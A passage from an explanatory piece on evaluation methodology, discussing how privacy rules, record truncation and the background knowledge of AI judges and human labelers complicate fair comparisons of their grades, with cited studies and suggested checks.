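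Privacy rules can also prevent matching. A hospital may let its own staff read a patient's record but forbid sending it to an outside company's model. Removing names and dates from both graders' copies gives them the same information, but a grader may need a date to judge whether a prescription was right. The hospital could run a judge on its own computers, or use invented records to measure how the redaction affects grades.

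Long records create a similar problem, because people can't read as much as an AI judge can process. If a team shortens the record for both, neither grader will notice what is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues limited each packet to eight passages and 16,000 characters. That was ample for short claims and small collections but could easily be too little for a long contract. In their system, a newly found passage could also displace one needed for the verdict. A team can check for such losses by taking a small sample of outputs and having one person search the whole record for each, noting whether the deciding passage reached the packet.

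Background knowledge is the hardest difference to remove, because giving graders identical packets doesn't change what they already know. Zheng and colleagues also asked their ten models to predict a justice's answer to the main legal question in each case, given only the facts and the question. The models' answers matched the majority opinion 90.9% of the time, while always giving the more frequent answer would have matched only 57.3%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly recalled the decisions.

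A team can estimate the effect of such knowledge by having labelers and the judge grade some outputs without supporting material. It can also write new documents for the test, which neither grader could have seen before. These methods are less useful when the team hired the labelers for their experience. A nurse who recognizes a dangerous dose can explain why it is dangerous, and the team can add the explanation to the judge's prompt, but it covers only one of the many dangers the nurse would recognize.
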